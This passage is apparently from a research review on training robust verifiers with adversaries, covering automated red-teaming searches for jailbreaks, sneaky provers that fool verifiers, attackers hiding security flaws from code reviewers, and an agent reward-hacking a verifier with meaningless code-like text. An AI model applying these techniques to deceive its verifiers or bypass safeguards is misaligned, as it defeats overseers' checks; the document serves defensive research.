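These success rates partly reflect the freedom to choose any request within a risk category. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed 1,000 attacks at 100 specific harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, the safety classifier Llama Guard classified only 66 as successful, covering 41 behaviours. The benchmark's own classifier classified 8 as successful, covering 7 behaviours. PAIR, an existing attack method, had fewer successes with the same mutator, 14 according to Llama Guard and 1 according to the benchmark's classifier.

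Two comparisons support the idea of stepping stones. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method succeeded more often than either a version that wrote every attack from scratch or one that only mutated attacks within their own cells. The team then searched for trivia questions that a chat model would answer wrongly, using topic, question word and length as descriptors. The search filled 97% of the cells with an average quality of 0.91 when it could build on stored questions, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it started from scratch each time. Mouret and Clune had weaker evidence. They traced the ancestors of four stored neural networks and found that the lines of descent crossed much of the grid, which shows that such paths exist but not that the search needed them.

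A full grid can still contain very similar attacks. Unlike MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming doesn't measure an attack's descriptors. It files each rewrite under the mutator's target cell, because a classifier might sort attacks wrongly. Removing the similarity filter raised the success rate to 99%, but it also raised Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap, from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing nearly identical attacks in many cells.

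### Repairing a chat model with the archives

Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives against Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the model to refuse the 1,200 attacks in 12 of the archives and kept the 300 attacks in the other three for testing. The success rate of these 300 attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on the benchmark behaviours also fell, from 14% to zero.

The team then ran the search again against the repaired model, and 39% of the attacks in the new archives succeeded. The mutator, judge and grid were unchanged, but the search could now tune its attacks to the repaired model.

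The repair helped, since the search had succeeded 92% of the time before it. But the new search still found a working attack for roughly 39 of the 100 cells, even though the training data contained 12 attacks for every cell. Training on examples from a cell evidently doesn't fix every weakness that attacks in that cell can exploit. The team expected further rounds of attack and repair to help, but did not run them.

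Little of the improvement probably came from the chat model becoming stricter. Its helpfulness, as rated by a reward model, fell only from 0.518 to 0.513, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point. The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of variety, because the team didn't train another copy on 1,200 attacks of a single kind. The lead researcher reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), that the method also contributed to the safety work on Meta's Llama 3 models.

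### Keeping more than one attack per cell

In the small archive above, attack 3 replaced the only attack on D because each cell had room for one attack. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. A judge scores each attack by the probability that the chat model's reply is unsafe, and the cell keeps every attack that scores above 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the small archive could hold attacks on both A and B, but it would still lose those on C and D.

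After 1,000 iterations against Ministral-8B, a small chat model, RainbowPlus had collected about 10,400 different attacks, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues report similar diversity for the two methods, about 0.84 as measured by 1 − Self-BLEU. However, Self-BLEU is slow to compute on large collections, so they measured it on only the best attack in each cell. The result doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so attacks added variety.

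To compare strength, they again took only the best attack from each cell. On one set of starting requests, these attacks succeeded 95.6% of the time against Ministral-8B, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming's. But the judge that selected the attacks and the classifier that measured success were both versions of Llama Guard, so some of the gain could come from attacks that fool this family of classifiers. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons because of this risk.

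### Training attackers to fill the grid

Rainbow Teaming collects attacks but doesn't train the model that writes them. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains four attackers, each a copy of GPT-2, to write attacks for a requested cell. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. When the attacker gets a request for category $c$ and style $s$ and writes attack $x$, its reward is

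$$r(c, s, x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x, y)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is the chat model's reply and $r(x,y)$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe. The other two factors are judge models' probabilities that the attack has the requested category and style. Suppose the reply is unsafe with probability 0.9, and the attack has the requested category with probability 0.8 and the requested style with probability 0.5. The reward is then $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.36$. If the attacker instead uses a style it often uses, and the style probability drops to 0.05, the reward falls to 0.036.

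Each attacker specialises in some of the styles. Every 400 training steps, the program checks which styles each attacker tends to produce, and the attackers take turns, each receiving the unassigned style it produces most. The attackers are trained with a GFlowNet, and each cell has its own store of old attacks to train on, so a common kind of attack can't crowd the others out of the training data.

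The results below are for attacks on the chat model Llama-3.1-8B. A cell counts as filled if it holds any attack, even one that fails. Each filled cell's score is the probability of an unsafe reply to its best attack. The total score is the sum of these probabilities, and the last column is their average.

| Method | Cells filled | Total score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
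| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Imitation of attacks for a requested cell | 75% | 64.0 | 0.55 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The new method's advantage on this model comes almost entirely from filling more cells, since its attacks are no stronger on average than those of the GFlowNet or plain reinforcement learning. Its average was lower than both on Gemma-2-9B and higher than both on Qwen2.5-7B. Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% of the cells, even though it aims at every one. Judge models sorted the attacks by what they contained, so many of its attacks probably didn't fit the cells they were meant for.

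Tests on smaller chat models added the method's parts one at a time. Several attackers with the ordinary GFlowNet reward filled more cells than a single attacker. Giving each cell its own store of old attacks raised the number further, and so did rewarding attackers for matching the requested cell. The complete method did best, ahead of a version that assigned styles to attackers at random. In a separate test on Gemma-2-9B, the total score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 99.6 with eight, but the share of filled cells barely changed.

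The new method was rewarded for filling the same grid that the evaluation used, and the competing attackers were not, so the comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of variety in general. The researchers checked one possible bias by having a model that took no part in training relabel the attack styles. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking held, with total scores of 96.2 for the new method, 71.7 for the GFlowNet and 55.4 for plain reinforcement learning. But the relabelling used the same list of styles, and the researchers note that other lists could change the scores. They also didn't retrain a chat model on the attacks to test whether filling more cells makes the retrained model more robust.

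### Variety only along the chosen descriptors

All these archives guarantee variety only in the features that somebody thought to measure. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that MAP-Elites can't add new kinds of cell as it runs. Attacks on a verifier weakness that nobody anticipated must compete for space with attacks on familiar weaknesses, as attacks on B did in the 2×2 grid.

Smaller cells won't necessarily solve this. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search reliably solved the hard maze even when each robot was described only by which of four grid squares it ended in. But when they described robots by distance from the exit, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the exit, so the search can overlook a robot on a promising route because another in a dead end is just as far away. For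 a verifier, a few broad types of error could be more useful than a hundred ranges of edit length.

Even exactly measured categories don't guarantee that a search finds different faults. Samvelyan's thesis also describes a search for situations in which a football-playing program does badly compared with other players. The search sorts these situations into 160 squares of the pitch by the position of the ball, which a computer can measure exactly. Failures in ten squares could still come from one fault, and so could the successes of ten attack styles against a chat model, as Ball and colleagues' experiments on internal activity suggested.

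*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments with language models, hand-designed descriptors produced outputs that differed mostly in presentation, not strategy. The paper calls for descriptors learned from data or from people's preferences.

### Can a search learn its own descriptors?

*AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) derives descriptors from behaviour, and it found varied controllers for simulated robots without any hand-made descriptors. It records how often each controller visits each combination of situation and action, turns these frequencies into a vector, and uses the directions that capture the most important differences as descriptors. To apply this method to verifiers, researchers would have to decide what counts as an attack's behaviour, since an attack on a verifier is usually a single text.

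Another approach is to ask a language model for descriptors, as *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) does for robot skills. According to the paper, it is easy to get descriptors that seem relevant, but much harder to find ones that both help the search explore and produce variety useful for the task. Its method therefore tries several descriptors in turn instead of relying on the model's first suggestion.

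The dictionary of strategies by He and colleagues may be the closest thing to a growing set of descriptors for attacks, although they didn't use it to organise an archive.

In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) replaced the preset grid with groups of attacks that have similar texts, called species. New species can form at any time during the search, which attacks an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One version measures similarity by embedding distance, and another asks a language model whether each text implies the other. In these versions, two attacks belong to the same species if a chain of similar attacks connects them.

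The choice of measure had a large effect. On a fixed collection of 3,139 attacks, the embedding version formed 167 species, and only 1.7% of their members were off topic. The implication version formed 10 species, and 80.6% of their members were off topic. One of those 10 held 96% of the attacks assigned to any species. A species can form as a chain in which each attack resembles its neighbours but the attacks at opposite ends have nothing in common.

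Shelar and Desell then ran each version ten times, with 2,000 attacks per run. The embedding version typically ended with 55 species and the implication version with two. In both versions, the 50 strongest attacks had a median score of 0.80 from a moderation classifier, compared with 0.60 for a search without species. Results varied a lot between runs, though, and in every version the strongest attacks became more alike as the search went on.

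The two versions differed more in which topics their strongest attacks covered. Among attacks that scored above 0.9, the embedding version had 21 species on 20 topics. The implication version had 70 attacks outside any species, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting request. Even without the grid, the search therefore still needed a definition of what counts as different, which now came from the similarity measure. Both measures compared only the text of attacks, so even attacks on 20 topics could exploit far fewer than 20 weaknesses.

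## Does a population of adversaries do better than one?

Researchers can train several attackers, called a population, against the same defender instead of making one attacker more varied. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* did this with four attackers and gave each its own attack styles. Most other work gives every attacker the same goal and relies on them to find different exploits. A population can also include attackers kept from earlier rounds. The clearest controlled comparison between a population and a single adversary comes from simulated robots.

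### Why one adversary can be too few

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, describe a robot that is learning to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind from the north or south. With invented scores for the robot, the game could look like this:

| Robot's strategy | North wind | South wind |
|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 |
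| Lean south | 0 | 10 |
| Walk carefully | 6 | 6 |

If the wind always comes from the north, the robot does best by leaning north. The adversary then gains by switching to a south wind, and the robot gains by leaning south. The two can repeat this cycle forever. No pair of fixed strategies is stable, and the robot never has a reason to walk carefully.

Now suppose the adversary picks a direction at random before each walk. Leaning either way scores 5 on average and walking carefully scores 6, so the robot learns to walk carefully. Neither side can then gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium, but only because the adversary mixes strategies.

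A single trained adversary usually can't produce that mixture, because it is typically a neural network that chooses a force at each moment with some random noise. The robot can predict the wind and lean against it if there is little noise, and the gusts cancel out if there is a lot. Neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side. Two adversaries, one for each direction, can do so if the program picks one for each walk.

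A verifier would cycle through the same weaknesses only if fixing one brought back another. For example, a small verifier might get worse at checking a theorem's conditions as it learns to look for missing cases. If the fixes last, training against a series of single attackers could work as well as training against a population.

### One adversary or three against a walking robot

Vinitsky and colleagues trained controllers for the simulated robots Hopper (one leg), Half-Cheetah (two legs) and Ant (four legs). The adversary adds its own action to the robot's, at up to a quarter of the robot's maximum strength, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. When there are several adversaries, each training episode uses one picked at random. Total training stays the same, so each of three adversaries gets about a third of the practice a single one would.

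They repeated the training with different random seeds, then tested each controller against the adversaries from other runs. Controllers trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, so success against the training adversary was a poor sign of robustness. Controllers trained against three adversaries generally performed well against those from other runs too.

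The groups of three could have contained weaker adversaries, so the team also tested the controllers without any adversary, changing the friction of individual body parts in eight ways that the controllers hadn't trained on. The scores below are averages over these tests and ten training runs. "Random physics" means training with randomly chosen friction and body mass instead of an adversary.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random physics |
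|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one improved the score on Hopper by 75%. The gain on Half-Cheetah was only 7%, or 13% with five adversaries, and there was practically no gain on Ant.

Even Hopper's improvement looks weaker when the tests are viewed separately. On five of the eight tests, the average score rose from about 1,170 with one adversary to 2,190 with three. On the other three tests, it rose only from about 500 to 600, and a controller trained without an adversary scored about 560. The population therefore raised Hopper's average score a lot but barely improved its worst case. Training with random physics gave almost the same average as the population, with scores between 1,560 and 1,710 on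 every test.

On Half-Cheetah, however, training with random physics did much worse than training with no variation. The controller had learned to do well at very low friction and did badly elsewhere. When Vinitsky and colleagues shifted the range of friction upwards, the problem disappeared. So variety chosen by hand can make the defender worse if one part of the range dominates what it learns.

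More adversaries didn't always help. The team tried up to eleven on Hopper, and the score on the held-out tests peaked at three, then generally declined. They suspect that each adversary got too little training, but did not test this. Three is probably not the best number in general, since results on Half-Cheetah were better with five.

The training didn't reward the adversaries for being different. They differed only in their random starting weights and training noise. This was apparently enough to help, but Vinitsky and colleagues say they don't have a convincing explanation of why. The population may approximate the mixture in the wind example, or training several adversaries may just make it more likely that at least one is strong, in which case variety isn't the cause.

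The strength of a single attacker can matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a more robust chat model than a 7-billion-parameter one. To separate the effect of attacker strength from the effect of having several attackers, researchers could train several adversaries, then compare a defender that faces all of them with one that faces only the strongest.

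### Does it help to remember old attackers?

Developers can also build a population over time by keeping the attackers, or their attacks, from earlier rounds. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this using Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. They rewrote warriors with a language model and chose which ones to keep with the MAP-Elites algorithm.

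They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, these specialists could beat or tie 96.3% of the opponents, but the average specialist could beat or tie only 27.9%. They then evolved warriors over repeated rounds, in which each new warrior had to defeat the winners of the previous $K$ rounds. The share of unseen human warriors that new warriors could beat or tie rose over the rounds for every $K$ they tried, including $K = 1$.

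Memory had a clearer effect on cycles, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. A memory of ten rounds led to 77% fewer cycles than a memory of one. In this game, new opponents were enough to make warriors more general, and the memory of old ones mainly reduced cycles. But each warrior has to attack and defend at once, so it is quite unlike a verifier.

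Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran a more relevant comparison on small learned reward models. In each of four rounds, they collected replies from a language model, used a much larger reward model in place of human raters to label them, and trained a new small reward model on the labels. They then trained the language model to maximise the small model's score. They compared three sets of training data for the small model:

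- data from the latest round only
- a sample from all rounds, with the total size held constant
- all the data from every round, which by the fourth round is four times as much

Training on a sample of data from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest data, while training on all the data did clearly better than both. Most of the benefit of keeping old data therefore seems to come from having more data, not from including earlier rounds. Averaging the scores of all the old reward models wasn't clearly better than using the latest one. Gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four. The adversaries were language models trained to get a high score, not attackers trained specifically to produce bad work, so including earlier rounds could matter more against deliberate attacks.

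*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) describes a growing population of attackers and chat models. In each round, a new attacker trains against a mixture of all the chat models so far, and a new chat model trains against a mixture of the attackers. The mixtures are approximate equilibria. An attacker also earns extra reward if its output differs in meaning from that of earlier attackers.

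The paper measures progress by exploitability, the total the two sides could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed the same. In the wind game, leaning north into a north wind has an exploitability of 10, because the adversary can lower the robot's score from 10 to 0. Careful walking against random winds has an exploitability of zero. In the experiment, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds. But nobody can compute a language model's exact best response, so a better-trained attacker might have gained more.

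The paper also compares the population with models that trained against one fixed opponent. The toxicity score is positive for harmful replies and negative for safe ones. A chat model trained against a fixed attacker averaged −9.65 against that attacker but +7.43 against attackers from the population. Chat models from the population averaged −6.90 against an attacker that had trained alone. The population did much better, but its opponents also kept adapting and its attackers had a diversity reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

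### OpenAI's prover–verifier training

The best-known use of past attackers to train a verifier comes from OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained learned verifiers for grade-school mathematics. Their main aim was to make solutions easier for people to check, but they also tested whether the verifiers became harder to fool. Each round has two stages:

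1. They train a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Each earlier round supplies an equal share, and half the solutions from each prover are correct.
2. They train a new prover by reinforcement learning, with instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it scores highly.

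Both models return to their original weights before the next round, so only the verifier's training data carries over. The problems have known answers, so the labels don't depend on another model's evaluation.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions as the rounds went on. But it shared its weights with the helpful prover, which might have held it back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky provers against the finished verifiers, using three rewards:

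- **Same reward:** the one from the original training.
- **Stricter reward:** the verifier's score for wrong solutions and a fixed penalty for correct ones.
- **Score only:** the verifier's score, whether or not the solution is correct.

Each of the first two attacks succeeded once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored them as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. The score-only attack succeeded once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

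Attacks generally took more training steps to succeed as the five rounds progressed, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of the three attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against any version after the first. With a thousandth of the prover's compute, the verifier was still exploitable by the same-reward and score-only attacks until the fifth round.

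This is fairly good evidence that training on provers from several rounds can make a verifier robust to new provers of a similar kind. But the attackers all came from the same model family and were trained by reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues describe their tests as "far from complete" and suggest adding established attack methods, including ones that use the verifier's internal workings. Their measure also tracks how long an attacker takes to find an exploit, not how many weaknesses are left, so a verifier with one serious but obscure weakness could look very robust.

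The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because it has no comparison verifier trained only on the latest prover. For one size of verifier, the researchers adjusted the share of data from each round and chose a mix that made robustness rise over the rounds. That suggests the mix matters, but it also makes the rise less surprising.

In their follow-up, Kim and Lee instead gave round $i$ a weight of $2^i$, so each round supplies twice as much data as the one before. With four rounds, the newest supplies 53% of the data and the oldest 7%, compared with 25% each under equal shares. They showed only two rounds and did not compare different weights, so it is unclear whether favouring recent attackers helps.

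#### When the verifier can recognise the attacker

If helpful provers are usually right, sneaky ones are usually wrong, and the two write in different styles, a verifier can learn to recognise which kind of prover wrote a solution instead of checking it. Anil and colleagues had worried about the same kind of accidental clue.

Kirchner and colleagues checked for this by using a very small classifier to tell the two provers apart. It was almost always right by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round. When they used the stricter reward throughout training, the provers stayed easy to tell apart, and later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. They suspect that the verifier learns little about correctness from solutions with such obvious differences. Adding more attackers with the same recognizable style would probably not help.

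They also tried training without separate roles, using the score-only reward for every prover. The verifier then learned from correct and wrong solutions by the same prover, which should make that prover's style less useful as a clue to correctness. The score-only attack generally took longer to exploit later verifiers, but robustness to the other two attacks rose only in some cases. Even training on attackers from several past rounds may therefore give uneven protection if those attackers all had the same kind of reward.

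### Four attackers against a code reviewer

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a learned verifier against several attackers at once. Its verifier is a 7-billion-parameter code reviewer that judges whether a proposed change to a program contains a security flaw. Four attackers write changes that complete a programming task while hiding a flaw, and four reviewers learn to catch the flaws. Each attacker and reviewer is a small set of trainable weights added to the same frozen model.

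An attacker gets no reward unless its code runs, passes the tests, completes the task and contains a flaw that a program can exploit. The reward is higher when the reviewers are less confident in the right verdict. The attackers also write safe changes, so a reviewer can't succeed just by recognising their style.

The method calculates each attacker's advantage by comparing its reward with those of other attackers on exactly the same task, against the same reviewers:

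$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k \neq i} R_k$$

Here $m$ is the number of attackers compared, usually two. Suppose two attackers get rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 on a hard task, and the average reward over all tasks is 0.5. Comparing both with 0.5 gives advantages of −0.2 and −0.4, which discourages even the better attack. Comparing them with each other gives +0.2 and −0.2. The reviewers get credit the same way.

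Every 50 rounds, the program also replaces the weakest member of the population with a changed copy of another member or a blend of two. It judges weakness partly by a member's results and partly by how much that member differs from its nearest peer.

Pahwa and colleagues tested the code reviewer on four applications it hadn't trained on. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed changes the reviewer catches and the share of safe changes it accepts, so a stricter reviewer doesn't automatically score higher. They also used the method to train a guard model that blocks harmful requests to a chat model.

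| Training method | Code reviewer's balanced accuracy | Attack success rate with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.3% | 9.2% |
| One attacker and one defender | 61.4% | 8.2% |
| Population, compared with the overall average | 62.5% | 5.9% |
| Population, compared with peers | 64.8% | 4.6% |

For the code reviewer, the population added only 1.1 percentage points when attackers and reviewers got credit in the ordinary way. Basing credit on comparisons with their peers added another 2.3 points. Even the 1.1 points may not come from having more attackers, because the population also contained four reviewers and the team kept the best one. An ensemble of four reviewers without this joint training scored 62.2%, almost the same as the population with ordinary credit.

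Another version compared two attempts by the same model instead of attempts by two different models, and scored 62.4%. The full method did better, but the team thinks this is mainly because each member saw twice as many different tasks. The gain could therefore come from variety in the tasks instead of the attackers.

The population helped the guard more. It cut the attack success rate from 8.2% to 5.9% even with ordinary credit, while refusals of safe requests stayed just under 4%. These attacks came from a fixed test set, though, so the result doesn't show how the guard would do against a new attacker trained to beat it.

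The team also removed the diversity term and stopped replacing weak members. This lowered the code reviewer's accuracy by 1.2 points and reduced the variety in how attackers hid flaws from 5.4 to 3.2 on a scale of six features. The team credits diversity for the difference, but it made both changes at once, so replacing weak members might explain some of it.

Having an attacker that keeps learning also seems important. Against a frozen attacker, the code reviewer reached 60.8%, slightly less than with a single attacker that kept learning.

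This variety was only in how the flaws were hidden. The researchers chose the kinds of flaw in advance and told the attacker which one to use and where to put it. When they added six more applications and five more kinds of flaw to the training material, accuracy on the unseen applications rose from 64.8% to 67.6%. This 2.8-point gain is nearly as large as the 3.4-point gap between the full population and a single pair. It combines the effects of new applications and new flaws, but it suggests that giving attackers more kinds of flaw to use can help about as much as training more attackers.

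## Can error types be generated by rule instead of searched for?

Pahwa and colleagues chose by hand which kinds of security flaw their attackers would hide. Developers could go further and replace the attacker with a written procedure that takes a list of error types, inserts each type into correct work, and produces examples for training the verifier. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they check their tests by planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect.

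### One correct solution and four faulty ones

Suppose a shop sells pens at £3 each and takes 10% off any order above £50. A correct solution for the price of 20 pens has four steps:

1. 20 pens at £3 each cost £60.
2. £60 is above £50, so the discount applies.
3. The discount is 10% of £60, which is £6.
4. The order costs £60 − £6 = £54.

Four simple procedures turn it into four faulty solutions:

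| Procedure | Change | Effect on later steps | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | step 1 gives £66 | the discount becomes £6.60 | £59.40 |
| Dropped step | step 2 disappears | none | £54 |
| Unjustified claim | step 2 adds "and large orders get another 5% off" | the discount becomes £9 | £51 |
| Needless padding | a new step after step 3 repeats that the pens cost £60 | none | £54 |

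The labels have to apply to steps because two of the four still reach the right answer, and a program that compares final answers would label those two correct.

Nothing in a padded solution is false, but *PRMBench* (2025), a test set for process reward models, still treats padding as a fault. It sorts its tests into simplicity (detecting redundant steps), soundness (scoring different types of error accurately) and sensitivity (detecting details such as missing conditions or misleading information). For a developer who only wants to keep wrong work out, wrong solutions with padding added are more useful examples, since the padding might lead a verifier to accept a solution it would otherwise reject.

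### Known labels and a fixed mix

Because a program makes each change, the developer knows which step is faulty and why. For this reason, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people check a model's reasoning, used inserted errors instead of models' own mistakes, which are hard to control.

The developer also sets the proportion of each error type. For the four-weakness verifier, 1,000 examples could include 250 for each weakness, whereas an attacker rewarded for severity would eventually aim almost all of them at weakness A. The mix can't drift toward one weakness like this, because nothing in the procedure learns. The developer can still choose a bad mix, though. Hand-chosen variation made the Half-Cheetah controller worse when one part of the range dominated its training. Adding more examples also doesn't make up for a kind of error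 that is missing from the list.

The labels also need some checking, because dropping an obvious step can leave a sound argument and moving a step can break one. In *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators checked 500 solutions after edits meant to leave the reasoning intact. They rejected 1.1% of the solutions with added confidence words, 3.6% of the padded ones and 11.3% of the reordered ones.

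### Inserting errors into logical proofs

In formal logic, a program can check the labels. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, built 20,000 training examples this way:

1. They generate a correct proof in symbols, and a logic program confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.
2. They pick a step $k$ and one of 11 error types that suits the rule used there.
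3. They replace the conclusion of step $k$. The logic program then checks whether the new conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and they discard the example if it does. Structural errors, such as circular reasoning, get a separate check.
4. They recompute every later step as if the false conclusion were true.
5. They translate the correct and faulty proofs into ordinary language with the same names and background story.

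Suppose a proof uses the rule that exactly one of P and Q is true, and P is false. The correct conclusion is that Q is true. One type of error is to read "exactly one" as "both or neither", so the faulty proof concludes that Q is false. Every later step that depends on Q is then recomputed to match. Otherwise, later steps would contradict the error, and a verifier could learn to look for the contradiction instead of checking the step.

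Chi and Wang trained process reward models on these examples and used them to choose among eight solutions written by an ordinary language model. The mistakes in those solutions were the model's own. Training raised the average score across seven sets of logic problems from 0.528 to 0.591 with a Llama model as the judge, and from 0.567 to 0.615 with a Qwen model. The strongest comparison models, trained on other data, scored 0.575 and 0.610. For logic problems, then, inserted errors seem at least as useful as the alternatives, but any advantage is small.

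Transfer to mathematics was weaker. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in other models' mathematical solutions, where the errors occurred naturally. The Llama model's average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Some of this rise may come from learning what the task is, since a score of 4.1 suggests that the untrained model could barely do it. The low final score is also hard to interpret because the test differed from the training data in both the subject and the source of the errors. Training another copy on the same number of natural errors from logic problems would help separate the effects of these two changes.

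The mix of errors probably didn't help. Chi and Wang adjusted the proportions to stop common types from dominating, but 54% of the examples still involve confusing "and", "or", "exactly one" and "both or neither". Logical templates easily produce those mistakes, which are presumably rare in algebra. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the errors that language models make in open-ended reasoning.

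### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

An inserted error could be a different kind of error from a real one, or the same kind but look different. Shihab and colleagues checked for the second problem. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to insert a plausible mistake into the middle of correct solutions, then reviewed 200 of the results by hand. The style and formatting matched the original in 98% of them. But a verifier may still detect patterns that people miss. A stricter test would be to train a small classifier to tell the faulty solutions from the originals, like the one Kirchner and colleagues used on their provers. The position of the errors is also a pattern, and a verifier trained on this data could learn to give lower scores to the middle steps of every solution.

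A list of error types may cover the errors a model makes and still not be enough to train it well. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. This barely improved performance, even on simple artificial tasks. The trained models were much worse at correcting their own errors than inserted ones, although the inserted errors covered the models' own errors well. Even when a model noticed its mistake, it often repeated it. A verifier might do better, because rejecting an error is easier than correcting it.

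Testing a verifier on inserted errors, as well as training it on them, can also make it look better than it is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), from OpenAI, trained a language model called CriticGPT to review code, partly on bugs that people had inserted. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. However, ChatGPT also beat the human reviewers when given only a prompt, so CriticGPT's lead over them is little evidence that the training helped. Counting inserted bugs also doesn't measure how many of a model's own bugs the critic would catch.

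#### Errors that an optimiser finds

For adversarial training, the more important comparison is between rule-generated errors and exploits found under optimisation pressure. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, give an example from a benchmark for AI agents that use apps such as email and calendars. Their verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact rules for details such as which email to answer and a language model for free text. To test it, they altered the reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then checked the verifier's verdicts. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and that the altered action sequences may not resemble what real agents do.

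When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill its final message with increasingly complicated code-like text that carried no information, and the verifier's language model accepted it. Adding a general check on the style of messages stopped this. They don't report whether the early version had passed the rule-made tests, but those tests make small changes to sensible actions, which would be unlikely to produce anything like this exploit.

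Arunkumar and colleagues' study of access-control explanations is more encouraging. Before training any model, they used a program to write test explanations for 60 cases. Some gave exactly the right reasons, while others gave only some of them, added irrelevant ones or stated the wrong decision. They then measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half. A verifier that checks only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, which is about chance. The verifier that ignores irrelevant reasons had an error of 0.208, because it can't distinguish padded explanations from precise ones.

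The team also recorded whether each verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. Together with a short pilot run, these measurements indicated how training would go wrong. When the verifier scored explanations too high and often ranked them wrongly, models padded their explanations. When the verifier's mistakes left the ranking mostly intact, training did little harm. The team had informally expected models to exploit a language-model judge, because it gave overly high scores at the start of training. But its selection error was only 0.090, and the model trained against it ended with a true score of 0.865, about the same as with an exact verifier (0.871).

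The amount of damage was much less predictable. Training with the verifier that ignored irrelevant reasons left the model's true score about 0.22 lower than training on the exact reward in the original experiments, but only 0.02 to 0.10 lower in ten replications with different software, models and settings. Five planned attempts to explain the difference failed. The approach also depended on anticipating padding. If the test explanations had included only complete and incomplete sets of reasons, this verifier would probably have looked fine. Rule-made errors can therefore reveal a weakness before an optimiser does, but only if someone has thought of that kind of error.

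### Three simple edits on five process reward models

Shihab and colleagues also used rules to look for weaknesses in existing process reward models. They edited 4,687 mathematical solutions, some correct and some containing an inserted mistake, in ways that shouldn't change the verdict. One edit adds steps that restate earlier ones, another reorders steps that don't depend on each other, and the third adds phrases such as "clearly". The table shows how well each model's scores correlated with the correctness of the solutions, and how much each edit lowered that correlation. The last model is an ordinary language model that they asked to judge the solutions.

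| Model | Correlation before | Drop from padding | Drop from reordering | Drop from confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

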